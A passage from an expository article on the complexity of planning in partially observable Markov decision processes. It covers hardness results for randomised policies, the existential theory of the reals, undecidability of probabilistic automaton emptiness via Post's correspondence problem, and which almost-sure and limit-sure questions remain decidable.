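Approximating the answer doesn't help either. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 88 per cent of the clauses. By the same construction, it is NP-hard to distinguish POMDPs in which the best such policy succeeds with probability 1 from those in which that probability is at most 0.88. However, NP-hardness is no longer a reason to think that one has to try nearly all $2^n$ assignments. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT takes $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor.

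The construction also explains the finite-horizon results in the table. An agent that observes nothing can still count its steps, so its policy is a list of $n$ answers and the same argument applies. If a coin flip instead sets every second variable and the agent sees the result, its later answers can depend on those flips. It can then reach Goal with probability 1 exactly when a formula of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$..." is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

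Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the number of states. An algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, although this may take exponential time. Guessing a policy and checking it doesn't put the problem in NP, because the policy may be too large to write down. With 51 variables, the policy's last answer may depend on 25 coin flips, so that step alone needs a table of more than 33 million entries.

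### Why randomised policies are harder to find

If a policy may randomise, the best probabilities can be irrational. Suppose a robot stands at one of two locked doors, each equally likely, and cannot tell which. It has one key for each door. Every attempt costs 1 at the first door and 2 at the second. A robot that always uses the same key fails half the time. A robot without memory that picks the first key with probability $p$ on each attempt eventually opens the door with probability 1, at an expected cost of

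$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{2}{1-p}\right).$$

The lowest cost is $(1+\sqrt{2})^2/2 \approx 2.914$, at $p = \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.414$. (A little memory does better. Trying the second key first and then the other one costs 2 on average.)

With $n$ equally likely doors and costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the lowest cost is $(\sqrt{c_1} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n})^2/n$. Deciding whether the robot can stay within a budget therefore means comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. Vlassis and colleagues use a discounted version of this construction to show that the search is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether $\sqrt{c_1} + \dots + \sqrt{c_n} \le d$ for given integers. A calculator settles most cases, but such sums can be very close. For instance, $\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{11}$ exceeds $\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{18}$ by less than 0.0002. The difficulty is bounding how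 many digits an algorithm must compute to be sure which side is larger.

The same paper proves NP-hardness for an agent that observes and remembers nothing and must draw its action from the same distribution at every step. The proof uses the independent-set problem, which is to decide whether a graph has $j$ vertices with no edge between any two of them. In the constructed MDP, each action takes the agent to a fixed vertex from anywhere, with a penalty of 1 if that vertex is the current one or its neighbour. The agent minimizes its penalty by choosing uniformly from a largest independent set. It is then penalized only when it repeats a vertex, which happens with probability $1/\alpha$ if the set has $\alpha$ vertices. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that no distribution does better. Apart from a constant that depends on how the process starts, a penalty of at most $1/j$ is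 therefore achievable exactly when the graph has $j$ such vertices. If the agent had to repeat a single action forever, an algorithm could find the best one by trying each in turn.

### The existential theory of the reals

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the robot's expected costs at the two doors. For a known $p$, the equations $p x_1 = 1$ and $(1-p)x_2 = 2$ are linear. If $p$ is unknown, they contain products of unknowns. Some $p$ keeps the expected cost within 3 exactly when the sentence

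$$\exists p, x_1, x_2:\quad 0 < p < 1,\quad p x_1 = 1,\quad (1-p)x_2 = 2,\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 6$$

is true over the real numbers. It is true, since $p = 0.4$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \approx 5.83$.

The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The name is also used for the class of problems that reduce to it in polynomial time. Finding a randomised controller with a given number of nodes is always a problem of this kind. Sebastian Junges and colleagues later proved that finding a randomised memoryless policy is ETR-complete, so it is as hard as solving polynomial systems in general.

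ETR contains NP, and John Canny proved in 1988 that it lies within PSPACE. ETR may be larger than NP because a solution can be too long to write down. The equations $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = x_1^2$, $x_3 = x_2^2$ and so on are each short, but $x_{100}$ has more than $10^{29}$ binary digits.

In October 2026 two manuscripts lowered the upper bound from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy. This hierarchy is built on the class PP, which contains problems of deciding whether more than half of exponentially many candidates pass a polynomial-time test. Level 0 is P, and each further level is PP with an oracle that answers problems from the level below. All levels lie within PSPACE. One manuscript is OpenAI's *Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy*, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The other is *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* by Meiburg (2026), who credits ChatGPT with almost all of its content.

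According to Meiburg, OpenAI's proof places ETR at level 26 and the ChatGPT proof places it at level 4. Both proofs also cover sentences with any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". An existential–universal sentence has one alternation, such as "there is a policy that meets the requirement for every value of an unknown parameter". *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) had shown that completeness at these higher levels of alternation doesn't depend on details such as whether the variables have bounded ranges.

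Checking theorems of this kind by computer is laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that a formal proof must establish even that obviously simple operations run in polynomial time on a Turing machine. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean proofs for many of the results released that month, but according to the collection some have none, so a result's inclusion doesn't show that a computer has checked it. The ETR result has other support, since the two manuscripts reach the same main result and researchers working through the ChatGPT proof have found that its most essential arguments appear correct.

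The new bound suggests that randomised memoryless policies are easier to find than finite-horizon policies. If both problems were equally hard, all of PSPACE would lie within the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, which would be very surprising. But the bound provides no practical algorithm, and the search remains NP-hard. The best earlier upper bound for square-root sums was also the fourth level of the hierarchy, which Meiburg's manuscript improves to a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle.

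### One policy for a whole PCTL formula

Even under full observation, deciding whether a suitable policy exists can be impossible. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2006 that no algorithm can decide whether there is a single policy, with unlimited memory, that makes a whole PCTL formula true in the Markov chain it induces.

A small example shows why memory matters. At Start, an agent can wait, which leaves it there, or go, which takes it to Goal. It should have a positive probability of never going, but at every moment it should still have a positive probability of reaching Goal:

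$$\mathrm{P}_{>0}[\mathrm{G}\ \neg\textit{Goal}] \;\wedge\; \mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\mathrm{G}\ \mathrm{P}_{>0}[\mathrm{F}\ \textit{Goal}]\big].$$

No finite-state controller satisfies both parts. If the agent may still go from every node it can be in, then it goes within the next $m$ steps with probability at least some fixed $\delta > 0$, where $m$ is the number of nodes. It therefore eventually goes with probability 1. But an agent could go with probability 1/2 on the first step and, if it is still waiting, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. It then waits forever with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots \approx 0.289$, although it may still go at any time. This policy requires the agent to count its steps without limit.

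A formula with a bound such as "probability exactly 5/8" can force a policy to maintain counters and simulate a computer step by step. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide whether a policy satisfying such a formula exists. If the formula uses only "eventually with probability 1", "eventually with positive probability" and "always with probability 1", finite memory is enough and deciding whether a suitable policy exists is EXPTIME-complete.

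It is also undecidable whether every policy satisfies a PCTL formula, if each policy is judged by its own induced chain. This is because every policy satisfies a formula exactly when no policy satisfies its negation, which is also a PCTL formula. The standard polynomial-time check avoids this problem by letting the agent switch policies between operators. For formulas that negate no probability operator, passing this check still proves that every policy satisfies the formula, but the check can fail even when every policy satisfies it. Checking one given finite-state controller still takes polynomial time for any PCTL formula.

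### When checking a fixed policy is hard

Some requirements concern a whole population of agents at one moment, rather than a single agent's run. Suppose a swarm of robots starts in room A. At each step, 10 per cent of the robots in A move to room B and 20 per cent of those in B move to A. After $t$ steps, the share in A is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \times 0.7^t$. This share first falls below 0.7 at step seven and never reaches exactly two thirds.

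With more rooms, the formula has more terms, and some of them can oscillate. The share in a given room follows a linear recurrence, in which each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the last few values, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a linear recurrence ever takes the value 0. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a long-standing open problem and recounts that reachability for distributions is at least as hard, even in a Markov chain, where there is no policy to choose.

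A simulation finds the moment when the swarm meets the condition, if there is one, but it is hard to know when to stop looking. If the shares settle away from the target, the algorithm can stop once they are close to their limit. In the difficult cases, the limit is exactly on the target's boundary, and the shares may oscillate around it forever. An engineer who accepts a small tolerance can usually avoid these cases.

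Tsai and colleagues also study populations in which the policy divides a quantity and chance acts on each part, as when a gambler splits money among several games. Computing the probability of a given outcome is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem), even when the MDP has only one action. Thirty independent win-or-lose games have more than a billion combinations of results, and different combinations leave the gambler with different sums.

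State explosion can also make checking hard. For compactly described models, deciding whether a fixed policy reaches its target with sufficient probability is PSPACE-complete. It is PSPACE-hard because any deterministic program with polynomial memory is such a model. Its states are the possible contents of the memory, each transition has probability 1, and the program outputs "yes" exactly when the model reaches a target state. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can solve an exponentially large system of linear equations in polynomial memory without writing the system down. Finding a policy for such a model is EXPTIME-complete, so checking one is still easier unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME. However, checking no longer takes polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE.

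A compactly described policy causes the same problem even in a small environment. A controller program with 64 bits of memory can have up to $2^{64}$ nodes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. The product of this controller and a ten-state POMDP may have ten times as many states as the controller has nodes, although the program might fit on one page.

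## Why can no algorithm decide POMDP success thresholds in general?

An agent that observes nothing can only follow a list of actions fixed in advance. Even for such an agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some list reaches the target with probability above a given threshold. The proof converts any computer program into a POMDP in which the agent can exceed the threshold only if the program halts. An algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

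Automata theorists call a POMDP without observations a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA). They call its actions letters and a finite list of actions a word. The automaton accepts a word with the probability that it is in an accepting state after the last letter. Let $\pi$ be the starting distribution, $M_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities for letter $a$, and $f$ a vector with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. The word $a_1 a_2 \dots a_m$ then has acceptance probability

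$$\pi^T M_{a_1} M_{a_2} \cdots M_{a_m} f.$$

The emptiness problem is to decide whether this probability stays at or below a given cutpoint $\lambda$ for every word. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved it undecidable in 1969. Later authors usually credited Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph reproduced the proof. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, corrects the attribution and presents a version of about three pages, based on a textbook by Volker Claus. The proof below follows Rote's version.

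### Storing a string in a probability

Consider an automaton with one rejecting and one accepting state that starts in the rejecting state. When it reads the letter 1 in the rejecting state, it moves to the accepting state with probability 1/2. When it reads the letter 0 in the accepting state, it moves to the rejecting state with probability 1/2. Otherwise it stays where it is. If $p$ is the probability that it is in the accepting state, reading 0 changes $p$ to $p/2$ and reading 1 changes it to $(p+1)/2$.

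In binary notation, halving a number shifts its digits one place to the right, and adding 1/2 then makes the first digit after the point a 1. Each new letter therefore becomes the first digit after the point. The word 110 produces the binary fractions 0.1, 0.11 and then 0.011, which is 3/8. Different words of the same length lead to different probabilities, so after 20 letters there are more than a million possible beliefs.

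The vehicle with the uncertain brakes also had infinitely many possible beliefs, but each return to Start only doubled the odds of worn brakes. Here the agent chooses every digit, so it can store any finite string in the belief, even though the automaton has only two states. But the automaton can't read the digits back. They affect only the probability of acceptance, so the proof has to rely on that number alone.

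### Turning a program into a matching puzzle

The strings come from a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946, now called Post's correspondence problem. The input is a list of pairs of words, for example:

| Pair | Top word | Bottom word |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 011 | 1 |

The question is whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, gives the same string in the top and bottom rows. Here AB does, because both rows read 1011, but BA gives 0111 and 1101.

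No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every list of pairs, because the pairs can encode a computer program. One can choose them so that both rows have to spell out the program's run as a series of snapshots of its memory. The bottom row starts one snapshot ahead. To catch up, the top row must spell out that snapshot, but the pairs that do this also write the next snapshot in the bottom row. Most of these pairs copy a single symbol, and a few apply the program's rules at the place in memory where it is working. The top row stays behind while the program runs. When the program halts, pairs that add more to the top row than to the bottom row become usable, so the two rows can become equal. A match therefore exists exactly when the program halts.

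To turn the puzzle into an automaton, we give each pair its own letter and run two copies of the two-state automaton, one for each row. Each letter now puts a whole word in front of the stored digits. For the word 011, which is 3 in binary, it changes $p$ to $(3+p)/8$. To do this, the automaton moves to the accepting state with probability 3/8 from the rejecting state and 4/8 from the accepting state.

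Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be the resulting acceptance probabilities for the top and bottom rows. Each new word goes in front of the earlier ones, so the agent must list the pairs from right to left. For the match AB, it plays B and then A, which takes $\varphi$ from 0 to 3/8 to 11/16 and $\psi$ from 0 to 1/2 to 11/16.

Equal strings give equal probabilities, but strings that differ only in their final zeros could too, because 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number. All words in the example end in 1, which prevents this. For other puzzles, we can insert a 1 after every digit of every word, which doesn't change which sequences match. The program then halts exactly when some non-empty word gives $\varphi = \psi$.

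### Testing whether two probabilities are equal

A single run of the automaton ends in acceptance or rejection and doesn't reveal $\varphi$ or $\psi$. The proof therefore needs an automaton whose acceptance probability is highest exactly when the two are equal. It uses the identity

$$\tfrac12\,\varphi\psi + \tfrac14\,(1-\varphi^2) + \tfrac14\,(1-\psi^2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac14\,(\varphi-\psi)^2.$$

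An automaton can produce every term on the left. Before reading the first letter, it picks one of three tests at random. With probability 1/2, it runs the top-row and bottom-row automata side by side and accepts if both accept, which happens with probability $\varphi\psi$. With probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies of the top-row automaton and accepts unless both accept, which happens with probability $1-\varphi^2$. Otherwise it does the same with the bottom-row automaton. Each test needs four states, so the automaton has 13 states, including the start state.

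| Letters in the order played | $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.496 |
| B | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0.496 |
| A, B | 7/16 | 13/16 | 0.465 |
| B, A | 11/16 | 11/16 | 0.5 |

A match gives exactly 1/2 and any other word gives less. But the emptiness problem asks for a probability strictly above the cutpoint, so matches need a small bonus that cannot lift any other word over the line. The new automaton runs the old one with probability 1/2, enters a bonus state with probability 1/8, and rejects with probability 3/8. The bonus state is accepting, but on every letter the automaton stays there only with probability $\gamma = 4^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the longest word in the puzzle. If it leaves, it rejects for good. For $m$ letters the acceptance probability is then

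$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac18(\varphi-\psi)^2 + \tfrac18\gamma^m.$$

Since $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are multiples of $2^{-Lm}$, the square of their difference is a multiple of $\gamma^m$. If they differ, the loss is at least as large as the bonus, so the total is at most 1/4, but if they are equal, the total exceeds 1/4. An algorithm that decided whether this 15-state automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem, and with it the halting problem, so PFA emptiness is undecidable.

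### Widening the gap by repetition

In the example, $L$ is 3 and the match has two letters, so its acceptance probability exceeds 1/4 by only 1/32,768. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found a construction that turns any excess, however small, into near-certain acceptance, so even an engineer who can tolerate an error of one per cent cannot ignore undecidability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) gives a version that turns an automaton with $d$ states into one with $2d+3$ states.

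The new automaton runs the old one many times, and each run is a trial. To move the cutpoint from 1/4 to 1/2, the new automaton counts a trial as a success with probability 1/3 regardless of the outcome, and otherwise only if the old automaton accepts. If the old automaton accepts a word with probability $x$, a trial succeeds with probability $s = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 x$, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when $x$ exceeds 1/4.

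The agent groups the trials into rounds, using one extra letter to end a trial and another to end a round. At the start of each round, the automaton secretly chooses what to look for. With probability 1/4 it looks for a round in which every trial succeeds, and if it finds one, it accepts for good. With probability 3/4 it looks for a round in which every trial fails, and then it rejects for good. If the round has mixed results, it starts afresh in the next one. It only has to remember which of the two it is looking for, whether the current round can still qualify, and where the current trial stands. If the agent uses the same word in all $n$ trials of a round, then

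$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = \tfrac14 s^n, \qquad \Pr[\text{reject}] = \tfrac34 (1-s)^n.$$

If no word of the old automaton has an acceptance probability above the cutpoint, every trial is at least as likely to fail as to succeed. Rejection is therefore at least three times as likely as acceptance in every round, so no plan succeeds with probability above 1/4. If some word has an acceptance probability $s$ above the cutpoint, the agent can repeat it $n$ times in each round. The ratio of acceptance to rejection then contains the factor $(s/(1-s))^n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. Long rounds almost always end with mixed results, but the agent can play as many rounds as it likes, so it can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

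The plans are extremely long. To exploit the excess of 1/32,768 and succeed with probability above 2/3, the agent could repeat the match 23,000 times in each round, but the number of rounds it would then need has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem covers agents that may act for any finite time, but it would not apply with a fixed deadline.

### A proof that uses only fair coins

*On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 1989) uses a different argument, based on ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds. The argument starts from a machine with a finite control program and two counters, which it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 and test for zero. Marvin Minsky had proved in 1961 that such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The agent's plan has to write out a halting run of the machine, with each counter value as a block of identical letters, so that 4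 becomes 0000. A finite automaton can easily check everything about this record except whether consecutive blocks have the right lengths.

In Rote's presentation, the automaton compares the lengths of two blocks, one of $i$ letters and one of $j$ letters, by flipping four fair coins. It flips a red coin twice for each letter in the first block, an orange coin twice for each letter in the second, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter in either block. The red coin shows only heads with probability $2^{-2i}$, the orange coin with probability $2^{-2j}$, and the blue and green coins with probability $2^{-(i+j)}$ each. These probabilities are equal if $i = j$. If $i = 10$ and $j = 22$, they are $2^{-20}$ for red, $2^{-44}$ for orange and $2^{-32}$ for each of the others, so red or orange is about 2,000 times as likely to show only heads as blue or green. The automaton counts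 all heads on red or orange as a sign that the lengths differ, and all heads on blue or green as a sign that they are equal. It ignores the comparison if neither or both occur. It also tracks $i - j$ modulo 12, so it always detects a difference smaller than 12.

The automaton accepts as soon as every comparison in one copy of the record indicates agreement. It rejects after ten copies in which every comparison indicates a difference. For a correct record, the two kinds of copy are equally likely, so ten of the second kind come before any of the first with probability below 0.001. For a faulty record, the second kind is at least 2,048 times as likely. Therefore, if the machine halts, the agent can succeed with probability above 0.99 by repeating the record often enough. If the machine never halts, no plan succeeds with probability above 0.01. A run of $m$ steps needs roughly $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$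 copies, or about $8 \times 10^{60}$ for ten steps.

This proof produces the wide gap directly and needs only two letters and transition probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Undecidability therefore doesn't depend on unusual probabilities or numbers with many digits. But the automaton has a huge number of states, and that number depends on the counter machine. The proof from Post's problem keeps the number of states small.

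### From automata to POMDPs

A PFA stops at the end of its word, whereas a POMDP runs on, so we add an action "stop", which leads to Goal from every accepting state and to Fail from every other state. The agent then stays in Goal or Fail forever. If an agent without observations plays a word and then stops, it reaches Goal with the acceptance probability of that word. Randomising doesn't help, because it only averages over words. Some policy therefore reaches Goal with probability above $\lambda$ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above $\lambda$. The amplified automaton doesn't need the extra action, because it never leaves its accepting state, which can therefore serve as the target.

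*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) uses the undecidability of PFA emptiness to show that no algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The paper extends this result to POMDPs with undiscounted total reward, average reward or states to avoid, and to exact thresholds on discounted reward. For total reward, giving the agent a reward of 1 on entering Goal makes its expected reward equal to its probability of success. For average reward, the agent can receive 1 for every step it spends at Goal. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), includes a detailed proof based on counter machines.

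Approximation fails because of the gap. In the amplified construction, the reachability value is 1 if the program halts and at most 1/4 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell values above 2/3 from values below 1/3 would solve the halting problem, even if it only had to work on POMDPs that belong to one of these two groups. The 1/4 was also an arbitrary choice, and any smaller positive number would do. It follows that no algorithm can compute the reachability value of every POMDP to within a fixed error below 1/2. An error of exactly 1/2 is easy to achieve, because the answer 0.5 is never further than that from a probability. (Whether the value is exactly 1 is also undecidable.)

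Sensors don't make the problem decidable in general, because an algorithm for all POMDPs would have to handle those whose sensors always give the same reading, and these are the PFAs. Better sensors can still make a particular POMDP easy, and perfect sensors turn it into an MDP.

### How small an undecidable case can be

One might expect undecidability to require a large or growing model, but Rote shows that a single small automaton is enough. It has seven states and six letters, and all its transition probabilities are fixed. (The paper's abstract gives five letters, but the theorem and its proof use six.) The only input is the starting distribution, and no algorithm can decide from it whether some word has acceptance probability above 1/7. The same paper gives several other combinations:

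| States | Letters | What varies from case to case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | starting distribution |
| 7 | 4 | starting distribution and transition probabilities |
| 28 | 2 | starting distribution |
| 18 | 2 | starting distribution and transition probabilities |
| 6 | 5 | a reward between 0 and 1 for the state in which the run ends |

The automaton can be fixed because Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed seven-pair puzzles in which only one pair varies, and that pair must come at one end of the match. The automaton always reads this pair first, so the starting distribution can include its effect. The other six pairs become the six letters. Adding Goal, Fail and the "stop" action gives a POMDP with nine states and seven actions. No algorithm, even one designed specifically for this POMDP, can decide the threshold question for every initial belief.

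In these seven-state cases, however, every word has an acceptance probability within 0.0001 of 1/7, so approximating the highest one is trivial. Each further letter shrinks the relevant difference by a factor of 100, so a match of $m$ letters exceeds the cutpoint by less than $100^{-m}$. Ruling out approximation as well requires amplifying this gap. Amplifying a six-state automaton with four letters gives one with 15 states and six letters, but its transition probabilities then vary from case to case.

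Claus proved in 1981 that emptiness is decidable for automata with two states. The cases from three to five states were open when Rote's paper appeared at a conference in 2025. According to Rote, six states seems to be the minimum for this style of proof, since the automaton has to track two strings and the square of their difference.

With a single letter, the agent only decides when to stop. Bell and Semukhin (2021), in *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets*, show that emptiness is still at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which also arose for the swarm of robots. Nobody has proved the one-letter case undecidable. Bell and Semukhin also show that deciding emptiness in this case takes at most exponential time if the number of possible accepting runs grows only polynomially with the length of the word. In that case, an algorithm can bound how the acceptance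 probability approaches its limit.

### What a program can still confirm

If some policy reaches the target with probability above the threshold, a program can confirm this by computing the success probability of every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. There are finitely many plans of each length, even when the agent has observations and a plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of them. The probability of having reached the target by step $n$ rises towards the probability of ever reaching it, so a policy that exceeds the threshold, even one with unlimited memory, must already exceed it after some finite number of steps. The program therefore eventually finds a suitable plan and stops.

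If no policy exceeds the threshold, this search runs forever. No other program can confirm in every such case that no policy succeeds. If one could, we could run it alongside the search, and one of the two would always stop with the right answer. Together they would decide the threshold problem, which no algorithm can do in general.

This asymmetry makes it harder to verify safety. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether any policy can make a partially observed vehicle crash with probability above 0.06. A search can confirm the danger by finding a plan that exceeds this threshold. Until it finds one, the inspector knows that the shorter plans already checked are not dangerous, but longer ones might be. The inspector also cannot calculate in advance when it is safe to stop. If a computable formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest successful plan, a program could decide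 the problem by checking every plan up to that length. Because the problem is undecidable, no computable function of the POMDP's size can bound that length.

If the question is instead whether the agent can stay out of a bad state forever with at least a required probability, a program can confirm a "no" rather than a "yes". For each $n$, it can compute the highest probability of surviving $n$ steps, and these probabilities fall towards the highest probability of surviving forever. If every policy falls short of the required probability, the computed probability will eventually drop below it.

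For reachability, no sound system of certificates can cover every POMDP in which no policy exceeds the threshold. If each of these POMDPs had a certificate, meaning data that let a program verify the bound, another program could confirm the bound by trying all possible data in order of length until it found a valid certificate. But no program can confirm the bound in every case where it holds. A system may still cover many models of practical interest, and the theorem doesn't establish how common the exceptions are.

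One particular exception comes from a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. The amplified construction turns this program into a POMDP with 15 states and six actions, whose value is 1 if the axioms are contradictory and at most 1/4 if they are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe they are consistent. If they are, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove the bound of 1/4 from those axioms.

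## Which questions about POMDPs can still be decided?

An algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target with probability 1. The answer depends only on the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in, so the algorithm never has to compute a belief.

### Keeping only the set of possible states

Suppose a policy reaches the target with probability 1 from some belief. This probability is the average of the policy's success probabilities from the individual states, weighted by the belief, so the policy must succeed with probability 1 from every state in the belief's support. It therefore also succeeds with probability 1 from any other belief with the same support.

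After action $a$ and observation $o$, a support $S$ changes to

$$\{\,q' : \mathbf{T}(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0 \text{ for some } q \in S\,\}.$$

A POMDP with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ supports. They are the states of a finite MDP, the belief-support MDP.

The robot with two keys can't tell which of two locked doors it faces. Its POMDP has three states: door 1, door 2 and open. The robot notices when a door opens. Suppose the locks are stiff, so the right key works only half the time, and the wrong key never works. Each failure with key 1 doubles the odds that the robot is at door 2, so infinitely many beliefs are possible. But only two of the seven supports occur, {door 1, door 2} and {open}.

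The algorithm checks that each state in a support has its own path to the target. Key 1 may open door 1 and key 2 may open door 2, so both states pass. A robot that picks a key at random on each attempt fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(3/4)^n$, so it eventually gets through with probability 1. Checking only the support as a whole would be a mistake, because with key 1 alone, {door 1, door 2} can still lead to {open} even though a robot at door 2 would never get in.

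Now suppose the wrong key permanently jams the lock with probability 0.001, and the robot notices the jam. The algorithm discards the support {jammed}, which has no path to the target, and then every action that might lead to {jammed}. This rules out both keys when the robot doesn't know its door, so the algorithm also discards {door 1, door 2}. It keeps {door 1} and {door 2}, because a robot that knows its door can use the right key. In general, the algorithm repeats these deletions until nothing changes. From any support that remains, choosing at random among the remaining actions reaches the target with probability 1.

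There are at most $n2^n$ pairs of a state and a support, so the procedure takes exponential time. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general. A support can store about one bit per state, which lets a small POMDP imitate a compactly described MDP with exponentially many states. Chatterjee and Chmelík recount in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent observes nothing. Each action then leads to only one new support, so an algorithm can guess the plan action by action and store only the current support, even if the plan is exponentially long.

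Supports can also provide lower bounds on the probability of success when success isn't certain. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that it is at door 1, it can act as if it were certain and use only key 1, which succeeds with probability at least 0.7. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) applies this idea to LTL formulas. Its method considers the parts of the support from which some policy is certain to succeed, and looks for the one with the highest total probability.

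### Objectives beyond reachability

A Büchi objective requires the run to visit a given set of states infinitely often, and a co-Büchi objective requires it to visit a given set only finitely often. A parity objective gives each state a number, its priority, and requires the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two priorities. Every LTL formula can be translated into a parity objective.

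For each objective, one can ask whether some policy succeeds with positive probability, whether some policy succeeds almost surely (with probability 1), or whether policies can succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired (limit-sure success).

| Objective | Positive | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
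| Büchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Co-Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) surveys the positive and almost-sure results for the last three objectives. Positive reachability is easy because a single path to the target is enough, and the agent can follow that path's actions without using its observations. For safety, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide because there is always a policy that attains the highest probability of staying safe.

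Supports, the sets of states the run could be in, are not enough to decide co-Büchi objectives. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example that has two states and no observations. The run starts in $q_0$, moves to $q_1$ at some random time and stays there, so it is bound to fail the objective of visiting $q_1$ only finitely often. But the support is $\{q_0, q_1\}$ from the first step onwards, however unlikely $q_0$ becomes, and it would be the same if the run kept returning to $q_0$.

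### The value-1 problem

The value-1 problem is to decide whether limit-sure reachability holds, meaning that the reachability value is 1. In a finite MDP this is the same as almost-sure reachability, but in a POMDP it isn't. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, give an example with four states and two actions, "wait" and "commit". We can think of it as a machine that starts cold and has no indicator to show when it is warm. Suppose each wait warms it with probability 1/2. Committing succeeds if the machine is warm and fails permanently if it is cold. An agent that waits $n$ times and then commits succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the value is 1, but no policy attains it.

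This case is easy to solve by hand, but no algorithm can solve every case like it. In the amplified automaton from the undecidability proof, the agent can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if some word makes a trial succeed with probability 0.51. If the best word achieves 0.49, the agent succeeds with probability at most 1/4. The possible transitions, and therefore the supports, can be the same in both cases. The answer to the almost-sure question is always no for this automaton, because any round that could end in acceptance could also end in rejection.

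Almost-sure answers are as robust to errors in the estimated probabilities as they are in MDPs, but limit-sure answers are not, because a tiny error in one probability can change the value from 1 to 1/4.

The value-1 problem also explains why positive Büchi is undecidable. Suppose the machine cools down after each success and the agent has to start again, while a single failure ends the run. The agent wants a positive probability of succeeding infinitely often. It can wait twice before the first attempt, three times before the second and so on, and it then never fails with probability

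$$\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdot \tfrac{15}{16} \cdots \approx 0.578.$$

The same repetition lets the agent succeed forever with positive probability in any POMDP whose value is 1. If the value is 0.9, the probability of $k$ successes in a row is at most $0.9^k$, so the agent succeeds forever with probability 0. An algorithm for positive Büchi objectives would therefore solve the value-1 problem.

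### What finite memory restores

The agent with the cooling machine needs unlimited memory because it has to wait longer each time. A finite-state controller can't count without limit, so each of its attempts fails with at least some fixed positive probability, and one eventually fails.

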